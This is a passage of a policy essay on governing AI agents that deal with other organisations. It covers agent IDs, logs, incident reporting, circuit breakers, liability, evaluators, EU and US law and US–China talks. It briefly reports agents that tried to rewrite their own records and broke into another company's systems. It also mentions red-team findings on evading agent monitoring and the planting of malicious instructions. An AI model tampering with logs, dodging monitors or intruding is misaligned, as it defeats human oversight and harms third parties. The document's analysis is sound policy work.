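A shop that deals with a stranger's agent needs to know who answers for it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the problem to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and number plates as well as driver training. Their equivalent of a number plate has two parts. An agent ID is a unique code for one running copy of an agent, with cryptography to stop others from faking it. Identity binding ties that copy, or its actions, to a person or company that the law can hold responsible.

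In the cancelled-flight case, the assistant would present its ID when it opened the airline's chat, and the airline's system would verify the ID and store it with the booking. The airline wouldn't have to learn the owner's name, which a trusted intermediary could hold and release only under agreed conditions, such as a legal claim. The login tokens that many websites use today do part of this, but each works for a single service. They can't connect what an agent does on two websites, or a helper to the agent that started it.

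*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a controlled market in which agents trade with one another. Before an agent could take part, its owner would have to enter it in a central register under a verified legal identity, even if another agent had created it. This rule is workable where somebody runs the market and can turn agents away. On the open internet, it would depend on each shop refusing unregistered agents, even though the shop would lose the sale.

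Registers also create risks. Thieves can steal IDs, and an attacker with a leaked record of the services an agent uses can see where to plant a malicious instruction. Whistleblowers may lose the anonymity they need. An agent with a valid ID may also be following instructions from a hostile email, so an ID is more useful for finding the owner after something goes wrong than for deciding whether to trust the agent.

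*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents without registering all of them. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the agent's supplier searches its records for that text to find the account. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when owners weren't trying to evade them. When owners did try, canaries that depend on the meaning of a passage still worked after paraphrasing. The method needs a supplier with records to search, so it would do little to trace an agent run entirely on its owner's computer.

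An ID could also carry certificates, for example to confirm that a person reviews an agent's payments. If customers prefer certified agents, testing brings in sales, and a careful firm loses less by taking its time. But certificates can attract the wrong firms. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. TRUSTe often hadn't carried out the checks it advertised. Certifiers therefore need supervision too, and those that compete for clients have a reason to be lenient.

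### Where the standards stand

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on agent identity, but so far only for agents inside organisations. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing standards could apply to agents. One of these standards, OAuth, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Another could create and cancel an agent's identity across several systems at once. The initial project would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, because a company has more control over its own agents. Later stages might cover agents that deal with the public.

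The project was still at an early stage in mid-November. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" on the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses there for AI.) The centre had published a summary of the comments, and NIST drew on them in a blog post warning that developers in a hurry were repeating security mistakes that identity systems have suffered from for decades. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The project is meant to produce a voluntary practice guide for firms, with worked examples.

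Other bodies are writing technical standards at the same time. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals for authorising agents, both named AAuth. One is now feeding into work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules, is developing another approach. There may be less wasted effort than this suggests, since *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) reports less direct duplication between the IETF and the W3C, the main web standards body, than one might expect. But an assistant's ID is no use to an airline whose system can't read it, and neither the airline nor the assistant's developer can fix that alone.

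### Logs and incident reports

Tomašev and colleagues want a record of agents' transactions and decisions that nobody can quietly alter. Each entry would include a code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changed an old entry, the codes after it would no longer match. This would expose an agent that tried to rewrite its history, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. The record wouldn't show whether an entry was true when the agent made it.

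Each party to a common log can keep its own data. In the hotel case, the assistant, the airline and the expenses agent would only need to store the same transaction number. An auditor with access to all three records could then match them and find the refused voucher. The airline gains nothing if it is the only one to add these numbers, so this probably needs a rule or an industry standard.

Incident reports would help with harm that an agent's maker can't see. If one company's agent passes a malicious instruction to another's, the first company may never learn what happened next. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that agents report incidents involving other agents, with filters to keep false reports from overwhelming the system. They also see a case for confidential reporting, as in aviation, because a company that reports its own failures publicly may damage its reputation. Confidential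 reporting helps an industry learn but doesn't hold anyone to account, which Chan and colleagues think will probably require government action.

Officials also need to decide what counts as an incident. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments that companies and others sent to NIST, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft consider existing federal definitions poorly suited to cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The assistant that removed a gym customer from a waiting list, for instance, was using the booking system on its owner's behalf. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a shared database of AI weaknesses, similar to the public catalogue of ordinary software flaws.

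NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation plan two sets of guidance on responding to incidents, one for attacks on AI systems and one for misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. Most failures in office software would be far less serious. But if one model misreads the same invoice at a thousand firms, each firm sees only a small mistake, and only someone who collects reports of such mistakes from many firms would see the pattern.

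### Automatic halts

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Even a very short pause can help. During the flash crash of May 2010, trading in one important futures market stopped automatically for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return, and prices there began to recover.

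Tomašev and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for agents. Software would monitor the market for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources. It would start with small measures, such as slowing the fastest agents or charging them more, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. The market would resume once the operators had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

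Suppose sellers' agents on an online marketplace normally make 1,000 price changes a minute. The operator could limit each agent to one change a minute when the total reaches 5,000, and freeze all prices for 15 minutes when it reaches 20,000. These limits would stop a fast price war, but they would also interfere with a busy sale day, and they would miss a slow feedback loop. In 2011, two programs pushed the price of a biology textbook to $24 million with few price changes, and only a limit on the price itself would have caught them.

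An exchange can halt trading because the trades pass through it. The open internet has no such central point, but individual websites could create one. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate entrance, called an agent channel. If self-copying text began to spread, a site could close that entrance while human customers kept using the site. Agents that pose as people would avoid the entrance, so the site would have to make it faster or more convenient. Chan and colleagues think the channel may be easier to establish while agents still have trouble with websites made for people.

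A small charge on each message between agents could discourage some runaway behaviour before a halt becomes necessary. At one cent per message, a booking that took 40 messages would cost 40 cents more, and sending a million offers to wear down counterparties would cost $10,000. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such charges have drawbacks and present their whole scheme as preparation for a much larger network of agents than exists today. Someone would first have to try the scheme in narrow, controllable markets.

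None of these halts gives a firm more reason to test its agent before release, and being able to undo the damage afterwards could give it less. Chan and colleagues propose standard ways to reverse an agent's actions, as banks reverse fraudulent payments, but warn that developers and users might then be less careful because someone else would cover the losses from their mistakes. They suggest making users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss.

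### Making the maker pay

Liability affects a firm's decision before release. In the earlier example of two rival firms, both would have tested if they had to pay for the harm their accidents caused to others. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm with no rivals should pay for a share of the harm equal to its share of the benefit. If the firm earns 40 from a product and its customers gain 60 beyond what they pay, it should pay for 40% of the harm.

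This is no longer enough when firms have rivals, because each firm also wants to be first. A government would have to make being first less valuable or make the firms' technologies less alike, and Choi and colleagues note that it has few tools for either. They conclude that direct rules on release may be justified. They also discuss work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who find that a tax on risk falls short because the regulator can't see how dangerous the developer thinks its product is. Guerreiro and colleagues propose regulating in two stages, with experiments first and public release later.

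Liability can extend across organisations only if someone can show who was at fault. In the hotel case, the employer could blame the assistant's maker, the traveller who set its preferences, or the airline that made its offer only in the chat. To avoid some of these disputes, Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring an agent to put down a deposit before it takes on a high-stakes task. The deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. This would be quicker than a lawsuit, but the overseer would become a target for manipulation.

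The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, which could include another company's agent. Individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost private data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the employer couldn't use it to recover the €160 hotel bill.

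### Tests before release and evaluators inside companies

If the law requires every firm to pass the same tests before release, none can get ahead by skipping them. This removes the advantage of carelessness more directly than any ID or log does, but only if someone enforces the law and firms can't choose easy tests.

Testing an agent alone would miss most failures that arise between organisations. A regulator could require a new shopping agent to be tested with service agents from ten other makers before release. It could also require those makers to supply test copies, which a single developer has no right to demand. These tests would cost more than testing the agent alone, and would still cover only a small part of what it could encounter on the internet.

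Some companies have already given outside evaluators access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from the evaluator METR had access similar to its own employees'. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

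Such access can reveal faults that outsiders would otherwise miss. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported that two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI watched its internal agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and discovered that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. The company now monitors every such run for its most capable models. But these evaluators work under agreements with the companies they examine, without the legal powers of a bank examiner. If a company ignores a warning, an evaluator can publish it but can't stop the release.

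### An agent built on someone else's model

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility along the supply chain, for example between a company that trains a general-purpose model, a second that uses it to build an agent that ranks job applicants, and a third that uses the agent to hire staff.

The model's maker has to document it and tell the second company enough about its abilities and limits to build on it safely. If the model is among the most powerful, its maker must also test it, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The second company carries the main duties for the agent, even though it didn't train the model, because software that ranks applicants is high-risk. The employer must assign trained people to oversee the agent and keep its logs for at least six months. If the employer had used a general office agent to rank applicants, it could have taken on the maker's duties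 as well.

The Act does take some account of other companies' agents. The maker of a high-risk system must consider foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include what may result from interaction with other AI systems. But these high-risk duties were postponed in July and won't apply until December 2027. Most everyday agents fall outside them, and the main duty for those agents is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Chan and colleagues think this duty could be a starting point for agent IDs.

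No company is responsible under the Act for what two low-risk agents with different owners do together. The employer could still have to pay the bill even if the airline's agent and the traveller's assistant each complied fully.

### The American position in December 2026

The United States has no federal law that requires approval for a new model, but its government has already intervened in releases. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open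 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

The threat of a forced withdrawal gives a developer a reason to be careful, but it works less well when nobody knows the standard. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Without that information, a developer can't be sure that its rivals face the same tests, so it risks falling behind them if it takes more time.

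Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All would leave stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Likely effect on failures between organisations | Likely effect on the advantage of skipping checks |
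|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Little | Depends on how often the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Only if the evaluations include other agents | Strong, for the models it covers |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Some, through liability | Strong, but most measures would take 18 months to start |

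The SAFE AI Act comes closest to passing both tests. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so someone who never chose the product could have a claim. The bill has one Republican backer. It is still a draft and may change a great deal.

U.S. federal AI policy has barely addressed interactions between agents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 enacted and proposed federal documents on AI. Only nine mentioned multi-agent risks, and one of these described measures against them in detail. By comparison, 332 mentioned attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security. Another risk, competition that leads to unsafe development, appeared in 251 documents, but only 41 of those covered it in detail.

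A language model classified the documents, so some may be in the wrong group. The count also leaves out general laws on fraud, contracts or price-fixing, which may apply to agents without mentioning AI. It ends on 20 January 2026, before the executive order. Even so, nine documents out of 684 is so few that a handful of errors wouldn't change the conclusion. New laws may also be slow to arrive, as one measure in the study took 664 days to go from proposal to law.

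### Calls for a slower pace, and the objections

Some of the pressure for rules comes from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation in November that would require developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. A rule that binds every American developer would address the problem Anthropic described when it dropped its own promise to pause,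 because no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by waiting.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, now an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Large developers can cope with rules that would keep newcomers out. Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for suspicion. The Next Web reported in October that the company had circulated a confidential bill in Congress, which safety advocates considered weaker than the main bill already there. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to let someone else draft it, though that interest doesn't make the rule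 wrong.

The cost to small firms depends on which firms the rules cover. A $2 million risk assessment would take 0.01% of the revenue of a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. Few start-ups train frontier models, so a law limited to those models would mostly spare them. The objection that rules burden small firms would be much stronger if lawmakers imposed the same duties on every firm that sells an office agent. Those firms could more easily afford lighter duties, such as providing a standard ID, a common log format and a contact for reporting incidents.

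Critics also fear that if a country slows its developers, it will lose ground to others. This is a serious objection to waiting periods, particularly when the leading companies in another country are only a few months behind. It hardly applies to IDs and logs, which don't delay model training. They may even speed up adoption, because a firm is more willing to deal with an unfamiliar agent if it can find the agent's owner.

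Nearly all of these plans address frontier models, and they would leave most of the failures that ordinary users encounter unresolved. Better tests of a model can make every agent built on it harder to manipulate. But no frontier-model law would stop an accounting firm from building an agent on a thoroughly tested model, giving it access to every customer's bank details and connecting it to an inbox that anyone can email.

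### What states have agreed

Agents from different countries will interact whatever their governments think, and so far the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have mainly agreed to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. If agents escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese company, officials could use the channel to explain that the attack wasn't deliberate. How well this works will depend on whether the officials know what happened. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

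The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

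Even a written promise of human control would be very hard to verify, because an operator can remove an approval step by changing software, with no visible change outside the building. Large data centres are easier to monitor because they take a long time to build and use a great deal of electricity, but their size doesn't reveal what their owners are training. Countries can partly check whether an incident channel works. If one country detects an intrusion by the other's agents and the other doesn't report it, the first learns that it can't rely on the channel.

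For everyday agents, a more modest agreement to recognise each other's agent IDs could be easier for countries to verify. Suppose a buyer's agent in Chicago orders parts from a supplier's agent in Shenzhen, and the two firms later disagree about the price. The incident channel is unlikely to help with such a small dispute, but with recognised IDs each firm could at least confirm whose agent had made the deal. Either government could test the arrangement with a few trial orders. The two governments would still have to agree on who keeps the registers, despite their distrust of each other's AI.
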